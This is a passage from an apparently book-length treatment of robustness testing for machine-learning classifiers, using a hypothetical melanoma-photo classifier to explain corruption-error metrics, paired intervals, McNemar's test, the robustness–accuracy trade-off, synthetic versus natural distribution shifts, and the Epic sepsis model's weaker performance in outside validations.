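The corruption error used with ImageNet-C, which compares a network's errors on damaged images with AlexNet's, ignores how well either network does on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure, which first subtracts each network's clean error:

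relative corruption error = sum over severities of (network's error − its clean error) / the same sum for AlexNet

A rise in error is an equal fall in accuracy, so the relative corruption error is one network's absolute gap between clean and perturbed accuracy divided by another's. The mean corruption error and the relative mean corruption error are averages over the 15 types of damage.

These measures can rank two systems differently. The figures that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, work out roughly as follows:

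| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy under noise | 11.4% | 29% | ResNet-50 |
| Absolute gap | 45 points | 47 points | AlexNet |
| Relative gap | 80% | 62% | ResNet-50 |
| Retained share | 20% | 38% | ResNet-50 |
| Corruption error | 100% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 104% | AlexNet |

AlexNet has the smaller absolute gap mainly because its clean accuracy was lower. It was 56.5%, so it could not fall by more than 56.5 points, and the noise removed four-fifths of it.

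The same reversal appears in the averages over all 15 types of damage. ResNet-50's mean corruption error is 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mean corruption error is 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that newer networks did better on damaged images mostly because they were more accurate in general. That is a reasonable conclusion about the progress of research, but ResNet-50 is still the better choice of the two for noisy photographs.

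### A small gap in accuracy and a large one in sensitivity

Every metric has its own gap, and for the lesion classifier they differ by a factor of almost 20:

| Metric | Clean | Blurred | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 2.2% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88.9% | 1.1 points | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 79.5% | 10.5 points | 11.7% |
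| Precision | 32.1% | 25% | 7.1 points | 22.2% |

The accuracy gap is small because it weights the gap for each class by the size of the class:

accuracy gap = prevalence × sensitivity gap + (1 − prevalence) × specificity gap

Because only 5% of the lesions are melanomas, the 20-point drop in sensitivity adds just one point to the accuracy gap, and the 1.1-point drop in specificity adds the other point. If only 0.5% of the lesions were melanomas, the accuracy gap would shrink to about 1.1 points, although the classifier would be just as bad at recognising a blurred melanoma.

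A clinic that monitored only the number of lesions flagged for referral wouldn't notice the problem either, because the classifier flags 280 of the original photographs and 280 of the blurred ones. On the blurred photographs, it misses 20 more melanomas but also raises 20 more false alarms.

The loss affects whether to use the classifier. On sharp photographs, using it is better than referring everyone as long as a missed melanoma is no worse than 171 false alarms. On blurred ones, the classifier misses 30 melanomas and raises 210 false alarms, which lowers the limit to about 56 false alarms per missed melanoma. A health service that considers a missed melanoma as bad as 100 false alarms should therefore use the classifier on sharp photographs, but when a photograph is this blurred, it should refer the patient or ask for a new photograph.

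### Flips behind the net loss

The classifier gets 40 fewer photographs right after the blur, but many more than 40 answers change. Suppose the makers compare its answers for each photograph before and after:

| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 68 | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| Benign | 1,650 | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 1,718 | 82 | 42 | 158 |

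The blur turns 82 right answers into wrong ones and 42 wrong answers into right ones. So 124 patients, or 6.2%, would get a different answer, but the accuracy gap reflects only the net loss of 40 right answers. If the blur had instead turned 150 right answers wrong and 150 wrong answers right, the gap would be zero even though 300 patients would get a different answer.

Drawing on earlier research, Siedel and colleagues suggest that blur can correct some wrong answers because cases that a classifier gets wrong tend to lie closer to its decision boundary than cases it gets right. The lesion classifier may have given a benign mole a suspicion score just above the threshold, and a slight change in the photograph then moves the score below it. The invented numbers follow this pattern. Blur corrects 21% of the wrong answers and makes only 4.6% of the right ones wrong, but there are nine times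 as many right answers, so it still makes more answers wrong than it corrects.

These corrections are mostly luck, and they don't help the patients whose melanomas the classifier now misses. The net figure is still the right one for estimating how many errors a clinic will see. Counting flips also shows how predictable the system is for an individual patient, who might photograph the same mole twice and get two different answers.

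Some robustness measures, including several tests in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, count changed answers regardless of whether they were right. By such a measure, the lesion classifier fails on 6.2% of the photographs, including the 42 on which it improved. Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate a similar "flip probability" from sequences of slightly altered images. When an image gradually changed in scale, the network ResNet-18 changed its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

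When there are only two classes, every changed answer is a flip between right and wrong, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes a network can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which affects the flip probability but not accuracy. Networks can therefore rank differently on the two measures. VGG-19 changed its answers less often than ResNet-18 (67% against 73% of AlexNet's rate), but it made more errors on damaged images (a mean corruption error of 88.9% against 84.7%). The two tests used different sets of alterations, which may partly explain the different rankings.

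### Intervals for paired results

The makers tested the classifier on the same 2,000 lesions twice, so the two scores share most of their luck. If the test set happens to contain unusually easy lesions, both scores will be too high, and much of that error cancels when the makers subtract one from the other. A standard error for the gap should take this into account. If b photographs go from right to wrong, c go from wrong to right, and n is the total,

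standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 82, c = 42 and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 3.1 points.

A common mistake is to treat the scores as coming from two separate groups of patients. The variances of the two scores then add up, which gives a standard error of 0.99 points and an interval from about 0.1 to 3.9. With separate groups, the makers would need more than three times as many photographs in each to get an interval as narrow as the paired one. Another mistake is to judge the gap by whether the intervals of the two scores overlap. They do here, at 88.6% to 91.2% for the clean photographs and 86.5% to 89.4% for the blurred ones, but the paired interval excludes zero.

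McNemar's test asks whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, describes how the test uses only the cases with different results, and starts from the hypothesis that success is equally likely both times. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 124 = 12.9

If the blur were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, a difference this large would occur only about once in 3,000 tests, so the makers can be confident that this blur reduces accuracy on lesions like these. The test doesn't measure whether the loss is important, because with enough photographs even a gap of a twentieth of a point would be statistically significant.

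For the melanomas alone, the gap in sensitivity is 20 points, with an interval from about 11 to 29. For the benign lesions, the gap in specificity is 1.1 points, with an interval from just above zero to 2.1. The sensitivity interval is rougher because it depends on only 24 flips among 100 cases.

When there are fewer than 20 flips, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* (2017) uses a "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which works from the exact probability of each possible split instead of the usual approximation. The mid-p test counts half the probability of the observed result, while the ordinary exact test counts all of it, so mid-p is less cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions and found that mid-p performed well.

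Suppose again that the classifier caught five of the ten melanomas on dark skin. After the blur, it catches only one of those five and still misses the other five. Sensitivity for this group falls from 50% to 10%, but the p-value is 0.125 with the ordinary exact test and 0.063 with the mid-p test, both above the usual limit of 0.05. Reporting "no significant effect on dark skin" would be true but badly misleading, because a test with ten melanomas could miss a very large effect.

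All these calculations assume that the flips are independent, so if there were several photographs of each patient, the makers would have to group the results by patient.

### When a smaller gap means a better system

The ISO/IEC draft says of the drop in performance that ["the lower the drop, the more robust" a system is]. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) interprets the relative corruption error the same way. This is harmless as a definition but becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose a system.

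The program that calls every lesion benign has a gap of zero, no flips and no loss of sensitivity. Its clean and perturbed accuracy are both 95%, which looks better than the classifier's 90% and 88%, so reporting the two accuracies side by side doesn't show that the program misses every malignant lesion. Reporting sensitivity does show this, because the program's sensitivity is 0% in both conditions.

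The reading can also fail for useful systems. Suppose a second lesion classifier scores 95% on clean photographs and 91% on blurred ones. Its gap is 4 points, twice that of the original, and its relative gap is larger as well. Yet it is more accurate in both conditions, by 5 points on clean photographs and 3 on blurred ones. In general,

lead under perturbation = lead on clean inputs − difference between the gaps = 5 − 2 = 3 points

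A more accurate system also tends to have a larger gap simply because of arithmetic. If a disturbance reversed 5% of a two-class system's answers at random, a system with 95% accuracy would lose 4.5 percentage points and one with 90% would lose 4, while one that guessed at random would lose nothing. All three would be equally unstable, but the most accurate system would have the largest gap.

Siedel and colleagues trained networks on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 with different amounts of random noise, then tested each network on clean and noisy pictures. The network trained with the most noise had the best relative gap, because it did slightly better on noisy pictures (84.2%) than on clean ones (82.0%). A network trained with about half as much noise scored 88.3% on noisy pictures and 88.6% on clean ones. Choosing by the relative gap would therefore have meant picking the network that was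 less accurate on both clean and noisy pictures.

If two systems have the same clean accuracy, the one with the smaller gap has the higher perturbed accuracy, but the perturbed scores alone are enough to show this.

The choice is harder when one system is better on clean inputs and the other on perturbed ones. Suppose one classifier falls from 95% to 80% under blur and another from 90% to 88%. If a share q of users' photographs is blurred to this degree and the rest are sharp,

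overall accuracy = clean accuracy − q × gap

The first classifier is more accurate overall if q is below 5/13, or about 38%. The makers could estimate q in a pilot study and should repeat the calculation for sensitivity, where the answer may differ.

The gap measures the average effect of one perturbation on one metric for one population of cases. Developers can use it to improve a system. For example, the lesion classifier's makers can see that making it immune to this blur would raise its accuracy on blurred photographs by 2 points and its sensitivity by 20 points, and they can weigh that gain against the drawbacks of asking users for sharper photographs. The gap may not predict how the classifier will handle other changes.

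### Whether robustness costs accuracy

If training a system to withstand attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, its makers have to decide which matters more. The usual way to train for robustness is adversarial training, in which software searches for small input changes that cause errors and the network learns from the altered inputs. Researchers noticed early on that this method often reduced clean accuracy, and they have argued since about whether the loss is unavoidable.

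Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it is unavoidable in an artificial problem. Each case has one strong clue, which points to the right answer 95% of the time, and a large number of weak clues, each barely better than a guess. A classifier that averages the weak clues can be right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who may shift every clue slightly can make all the weak ones point the wrong way, while the shift is too small to reverse the strong one. If the strong clue is right with probability p, and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ,

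worst-case accuracy ≤ p × δ / (1 − p)

If p is 95%, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean cases can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue has 95% accuracy in both conditions. By the formula for overall accuracy, the first classifier is better only if attackers alter less than 5% of the inputs.

The proof depends on how Tsipras and colleagues constructed the data, so the dispute moved to whether real data are similar. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while a typical attack may change each value by at most 0.031. The attack therefore cannot turn a picture from one class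 into a known picture from another. They proved that when classes are separated by more than twice the size of the attack, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is perfectly accurate with and without the attack. They blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods, and found that adding dropout, a common technique against overfitting, to some of these methods improved accuracy both with and without the attack.

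This is a good argument against treating the trade-off as a law, but it has limits. The classifier in the proof requires the distance to every possible picture in a class, and a developer has only a sample. The distance between existing pictures also doesn't rule out a picture in between that people would place in the other class, and Tramèr and colleagues made such pictures. Medical images may also lack this separation, since an early melanoma can look almost exactly like a benign mole.

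Recent theory has made the disagreement more precise. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, in two-class problems where the classifier can take any shape, the boundary of the best classifier under attack stays close to that of the best ordinary classifier. If the ordinary boundary is smooth, the distance between the two is at most proportional to the size of the attack. If it has corners, the distance is at most proportional to the square root of that size. This result limits how far the boundary moves, which is different from limiting the change in the share of correct answers. With finite data, it also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, and a small photograph has more than 150,000 such values. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal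 Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount in some versions of the problem it studies and not at all in others.

In practice, adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and the average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. Bunzel also calls this difference an "accuracy gap", but it compares two models on the same clean inputs rather than one model on clean and perturbed inputs. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no score for the exact one was available, but leaving those out still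 gives average losses of 4 to 14 points. The newest of the models dates from 2024.

Part of the loss seems to come from the training method. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that weakening the attacks on training images close to the decision boundary hardly affected robustness but could improve clean accuracy. They based a training method partly on this finding and report that it balances the two scores better than 14 earlier methods.

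A trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for ordinary photographs. Developers who use current methods should still expect to lose some clean accuracy when they train for worst-case robustness. The evidence is more encouraging for accidental damage such as blur and noise. Siedel and colleagues found that training with a moderate amount of noise cut the clean error on a simple data set with two input values from 0.47% to 0.22%, and also reduced errors on noisy inputs. On CIFAR-10, the gain in clean accuracy was not statistically significant. In the ImageNet-C experiments, the larger network ResNeXt-101 had a lower clean error than ResNet-50 (21.0% against 23.9%) and a lower mean corruption error (62.2% against 76.7%).

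### What a report should contain

A report on a perturbation test should give the clean and perturbed scores for each metric, with the counts behind them. Readers can then calculate any version of the gap and see whether a system with a small gap is good or useless. The report should also give the number of flips in each direction, from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct, because readers need these numbers to calculate the paired interval or check McNemar's test and can't work them out from the two scores.

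Testers need to report results for each class when one class is rare, and to give each subgroup its own counts and intervals. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 allows testers to break results down by region of the data but requires them to justify the division, so that it doesn't skew the evaluation. The makers should therefore choose the subgroups before they see the results.

Each severity also needs its own line. An average gap of 2 points over five severities could mean a loss of 2 points at every level, or no loss at the first four and 10 points at the last. The makers might look for a general weakness in the first case, but could have the app reject the worst photographs in the second.

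For the lesion classifier, the main entry could read: "Gaussian blur of 0.3 mm reduced sensitivity from 90% to 70%, a loss of 20 points (95% paired interval 11 to 29), and specificity from 90% to 88.9%, a loss of 1.1 points (0 to 2.1). The classifier's answer changed for 124 of 2,000 patients, from right to wrong for 82 and from wrong to right for 42."

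## Whether a small gap predicts reliable performance in use

Suppose the makers retrain the lesion classifier, and the new version loses only two points of sensitivity under a blur of 0.3 mm, where the original lost 20. They would like to tell patients that the app works even if their hands shake. The new version must also do well on sharp photographs, since a program that never flags anything has no gap at all. Beyond that, the conclusion depends on five premises:

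- the simulated changes resemble the ones that occur in use
- the makers know how often each change occurs
- they did not fit the classifier to the tests
- they searched hard enough for failures
- conditions in use stay the same

### Simulated and natural changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. A shift is synthetic if testers create it by altering existing images, and natural if it is already present in unaltered ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to find out whether models that withstand one kind of shift also withstand the other. Their natural shifts included Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set and neighbouring video frames.

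More accurate models tend to do better on everything, which makes almost any two tests seem to agree. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the results of 78 models without special training for robustness. The curve gives the accuracy to expect on shifted images at each level of clean accuracy, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from clean accuracy

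Suppose the curve predicts a perturbed accuracy of 78% for a model with a clean accuracy of 90%, and 94% for one with 98%. Two models that match these predictions have gaps of 12 and 4 points, but both have an effective robustness of zero, because the curve predicts a smaller gap for the more accurate model. A third model that falls from 90% to 82% has a larger gap than the second, at 8 points, but its effective robustness is 4 points because the curve predicts only 78%.

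A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On one set of video frames, models trained to withstand attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without this training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and consider a method useful only if it improves both measures.

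Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness on the rebuilt test set. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24 for damage such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for deliberate attacks. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and even the best of these models reduced the accuracy drop on the rebuilt test set only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

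This is strong evidence against using an average over many simulated changes as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence against using simulated blur to predict performance on blurred photographs, because the rebuilt test set contains ordinary pictures. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tests this more directly with 1,000 real blurry photographs. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the researchers found them by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with "blurry". Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also did so on the real blurry photographs. But two of the four methods, pretraining and a network component called self-attention, didn't help with paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

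*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) suggests how both sets of results could be right. Robustness may carry over from a simulated change to a real one when the two look alike, and not otherwise. The paper does not test this on real photographs.

A later comparison fits their suggestion only partly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores on 15 types of simulated damage with their scores on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night:

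| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that simulated damage is a reliable proxy. The brightness result isn't a serious objection, because the simulated change makes pictures lighter and so doesn't imitate night. The fog result is more worrying, because simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

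These correlations are also between raw scores, so they may partly reflect better models doing better everywhere. And a high correlation doesn't mean that simulated and real damage lower scores equally. If simulated snow lowered every model's score by 5 points and real snow lowered it by 25, the correlation could still be perfect. The result is therefore better evidence for using simulated damage to compare models than for using it to predict how a given model will perform. *DispBench* (2025), a benchmark for a different vision task, cites the street-scene result and calls it "a safe assumption" that the same would hold elsewhere, but doesn't test this.

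The makers of the lesion classifier can check at modest cost whether simulated blur resembles real blur. They could photograph a few hundred benign moles twice, once in focus and once slightly out of focus, then blur the sharp photographs by the same amount in software. If both kinds of blur change the suspicion scores by about the same amount, the simulation is probably adequate for benign lesions. This test needs no new melanoma patients, but it doesn't measure sensitivity.

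### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

If simulated changes are an uncertain guide, perhaps clean accuracy itself predicts how a model will do on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large networks. For many shifts, the results lay almost exactly on a straight line after they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

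Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years than the training data. The models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the line gives the predictions of 78% and 94% in the example above.

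Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. When they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. In the exception most relevant to medicine, models looked for breast cancer in slides of lymph node tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

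Recent work has found more exceptions, some inside data that seemed to follow the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 images from another. Across all these images, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.86. But in a subset of 55,000 images the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on the subset. Gains on the other images were large enough to hide this. The models that were better overall did worse for patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, among others.

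Salaudeen and colleagues used software to search for a subset with a negative correlation, and a long enough search can find almost any pattern. They partly address this problem by choosing the subset with some models and measuring the correlation with others. Random subsets did not show the reversal, and in a collection of photographs and drawings the largest clearly reversed subset was only 6% of the images. The reversal is thus a property of some data sets, and a developer can't tell from the overall trend whether it is present. Teney, Lin and colleagues had also found negative correlations in several real data sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the usual positive trend to benchmarks that leave out the harmful shifts.

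For language models, success on one unfamiliar data set is a poor guide to success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) adapted two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other data sets for the same task. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on familiar sentences and 86.0% on one unfamiliar set, but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. After controlling for accuracy on familiar data, the researchers found no consistent relation between scores on different unfamiliar sets. Scores on two sets could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another.

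The models had at most 32 billion parameters and learned from no more than 128 examples of the task, so the strongest current models may behave more consistently. Still, the study gives no reason to expect a model that does well on one shifted dataset to do well on another.

Even where the linear trend holds, it is of limited practical use. The makers of the lesion classifier could fit the line for a new clinic only if somebody had already tested many models on labelled photographs from that clinic. If they had those photographs, they could test their own classifier on them directly.

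### How often each change occurs

The gap compares two conditions, whereas patients send a mixture of photographs. Suppose a pilot study shows that 20% of the phone app's photographs are blurred by about 0.3 mm and the rest are sharp. For the original classifier,

expected sensitivity = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

The gap would be 20 points whether blur affected 1% of photographs or 60%, but expected sensitivity would be 89.8% in the first case and 78% in the second. A small gap under a common change can also lower overall sensitivity more than a large gap under a rare one. A loss of 5 points on half of all photographs lowers it by 2.5 points, while a loss of 20 points on one photograph in twenty lowers it by 1 point.

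The calculation requires the share of melanoma photographs that are blurred, not the share of all lesion photographs. If melanomas were more often on the back, where people struggle to aim a phone, half of the melanoma photographs might be blurred. Sensitivity would then be 80%, but the overall share of blurred photographs would hardly change because melanomas are rare.

The overall share of blurred photographs is fairly easy to measure because it requires no diagnoses. If 100 of 500 pilot photographs are blurred, the 95% interval for the share runs from 16.7% to 23.7%. This puts the expected sensitivity between 85.3% and 86.7%, provided that melanoma photographs are blurred as often as others. Uncertainty about the gap matters more. Its interval of 11 to 29 points gives an expected sensitivity from 84.2% to 87.8%, before including the uncertainty about sensitivity on sharp photographs.

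Some photographs will have faults that nobody tested. Suppose 75% are sharp, 20% are blurred and 5% have another problem, such as glare. Sensitivity in the last group could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall sensitivity could be anything from 81.5% to 86.5%. Leaving the group out of the calculation would give 85.8%, which assumes without evidence that the classifier is about as sensitive on those photographs as on the rest.

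A provider may not be able to know how often each change occurs, because the frequencies differ between customers. A clinic with a trained photographer, for example, may get almost no blur. In that case the provider can report sensitivity for each change and severity, and each customer can do the calculation with its own frequencies. Customers couldn't do this if the report gave only an average gap.

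### Systems fitted to the tests

Mintun and colleagues showed that researchers can follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's request not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C and still fit their networks to them. They trained networks on altered pictures, none of which had motion blur. Some alterations overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks rather like motion blur. Networks trained on these did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean pictures, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

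To test this more generally, they tried all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations to the training pictures. They used the features that a neural network extracts from images to measure how closely each type of test damage resembled the most similar training alteration. The closer the match, the lower the error tended to be, and the relation was strong for 12 of the 15 types of damage. In another experiment, networks handled a type of noise well even when very few of their training pictures contained it.

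Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from ten types of image damage that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. They chose the severities so that both tests were about equally hard for an ordinary network, with error rates of 58.1% on the old test and 57.7% on the new. All the special training methods they tried had higher error rates on the new test, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The error rate of Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, rose from 49.3% to 56.6%, so its lead over the ordinary network fell from 8.8 points to 1.1.

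Some of the improvement remained on the new test, where the best combination of methods had an error rate of 48.3%, 9.4 points lower than the ordinary network's. Robustness to unfamiliar damage is therefore possible, but the score on the familiar test was an overestimate of it.

Deliberately training a model on a benchmark's distortions can shrink the gap much further. *LAION-C* reports an experiment in which a large model, pretrained on web images, was then trained on pictures with the benchmark's six distortions. Its average accuracy on the distorted test images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted ones fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%, so the gap shrank from about 43 points to 12. The experiment was meant to check that the distorted pictures were recognisable at all, and the paper suggests that the model may have learned to use features that people would not.

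Models trained on web images can be fitted to a test without anyone intending it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that large web training sets may already contain the kinds of images that a test treats as new. Taori and colleagues found that larger and more varied training data help, but some of that improvement may come from training on images similar to those in the test.

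Product makers should still train on the changes they expect, but they need to test on other changes to see how the classifier handles ones they didn't expect. Mintun and colleagues propose dividing the types of damage into training, tuning and test sets, as developers already do with images. The makers could train on blur and noise, for example, and reserve glare for the final test. Reserving a second kind of blur instead would be much less informative.

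### How hard the testers searched

A search for failures gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, such as the 82% in the earlier lesion photograph example. A better search of the same permitted changes might find errors on another 9% of the photographs, which would lower the figure to 73%. Adding searches can never raise it, because a photograph counts as a failure if any permitted change causes an error.

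Most searches use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to bring the model closer to an error. These searches can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For instance, if a system first rounds every pixel value, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. An attacker may still be able to cause errors by getting around the rounding, perhaps with an approximate gradient.

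Published defences have often failed in this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. The researchers designed attacks for each of these seven and defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set for an attacker.

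Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, into a standard test that needs no adjustment for each model. When they applied it to more than 50 models from recent papers, accuracy under attack was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

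Many of the models kept some of their robustness under the stronger attacks, so these results don't show that every claim of worst-case robustness is false. A standard set of attacks also makes it harder for developers to choose a weak one, by accident or on purpose. But Croce and Hein's figures are upper bounds too, and a defence with an unusual design may need an attack made for it. Testers can easily check for a faulty search by removing the limit on the size of the change. A working search should then succeed on nearly every photograph, because it could replace a melanoma with a benign mole.

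A related problem is that tests of typical changes can be too narrow. If the makers test blur only at 0.1 and 0.3 mm, or only on photographs of light skin, they can miss failures that a wider set of ordinary tests would find.

### Conditions that change

An update to a phone's camera software may change how it sharpens or smooths skin. Patients may also change how they use the app once they trust it. A test run before these changes doesn't cover them.

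Performance can stay predictable despite some changes over time. Miller and colleagues studied satellite models trained on images from 2002 to 2013, and the models' accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 still followed the usual line closely. The makers can also watch for some changes without knowing any diagnoses. If the share of blurred photographs rose from 20% to 40%, with melanomas affected equally, the original classifier's expected sensitivity would fall from 86% to 82%. But measuring blur won't reveal a change that affects sharp photographs.

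Systems built on general-purpose models are harder to validate with a single round of tests, because people keep finding new uses for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that ensuring their robustness is more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed classifier. It points out that language models face shifts in users' goals and in how users interact with the model, as well as in the text they enter.

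### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic, a US maker of hospital records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company's own documents and related reports gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at Michigan Medicine then tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, in what they described as its first independent validation. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

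Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. At the threshold the hospital used, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed about 1,700 of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%. Its precision was 12%, so only about one in eight patients it flagged had sepsis.

Part of the difference came from how the two sides defined a correct answer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis began, which matters because a warning is of little use once a doctor has recognised the illness. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed,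 research finds* reports that the Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

The Epic sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. TechTarget reports on a review of 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, published up to August 2025, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

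The published comparison did not include a perturbation test, so this case doesn't show that such tests fail, but it does show the limits of what one could have revealed. Epic could have added noise to every blood pressure reading and found a tiny gap, and the labels would still have come from billing codes. Altering the records of existing patients also wouldn't have added patients from a cancer ward. Finding these problems required testing on new patients, with labels that doctors accept.

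### What synthetic tests can do

Synthetic tests are still worth running, partly because they take little time and effort. A computer can blur 2,000 photographs in a few minutes. To collect 100 new melanomas in naturally blurred photographs, developers would need about 2,000 such photographs at the clinic's prevalence of 5%, or about 20,000 at the 0.5% expected among the general public. Developers can also repeat a synthetic test after every change to the model, whereas a field trial may take months.

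Synthetic tests also isolate causes, because the patients and labels stay the same. If sensitivity were 20 points lower at a new clinic, the cause could be the camera, the light, the patients or the labels, and the makers wouldn't know what to repair. Synthetic tests can also cover conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a child running in front of a self-driving car in fog.

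Perturbation tests are most useful for refuting claims. A claim that a lesion classifier withstands any blur up to 0.3 mm is false if the classifier fails under a simulated blur of that size while the lesion is still readable. This is true however often such blur occurs in use, and whether or not the developers trained on blur. The failure is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the classifier works on patients' own photographs, because real blur might be milder or look different. Even then, the developers would have to explain why a 20-point loss in the test is not a concern.

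A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one, but it is still useful. It is stronger evidence if a fragile system would probably have failed the test, which is more likely when the test uses realistic changes that the developers hadn't trained the system on. A provider with a limited budget can therefore run the synthetic tests first and fix what fails, then use the expensive real photographs to check the changes that the classifier appears to handle, starting with the most common.

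## How acceptance thresholds are set for a particular system

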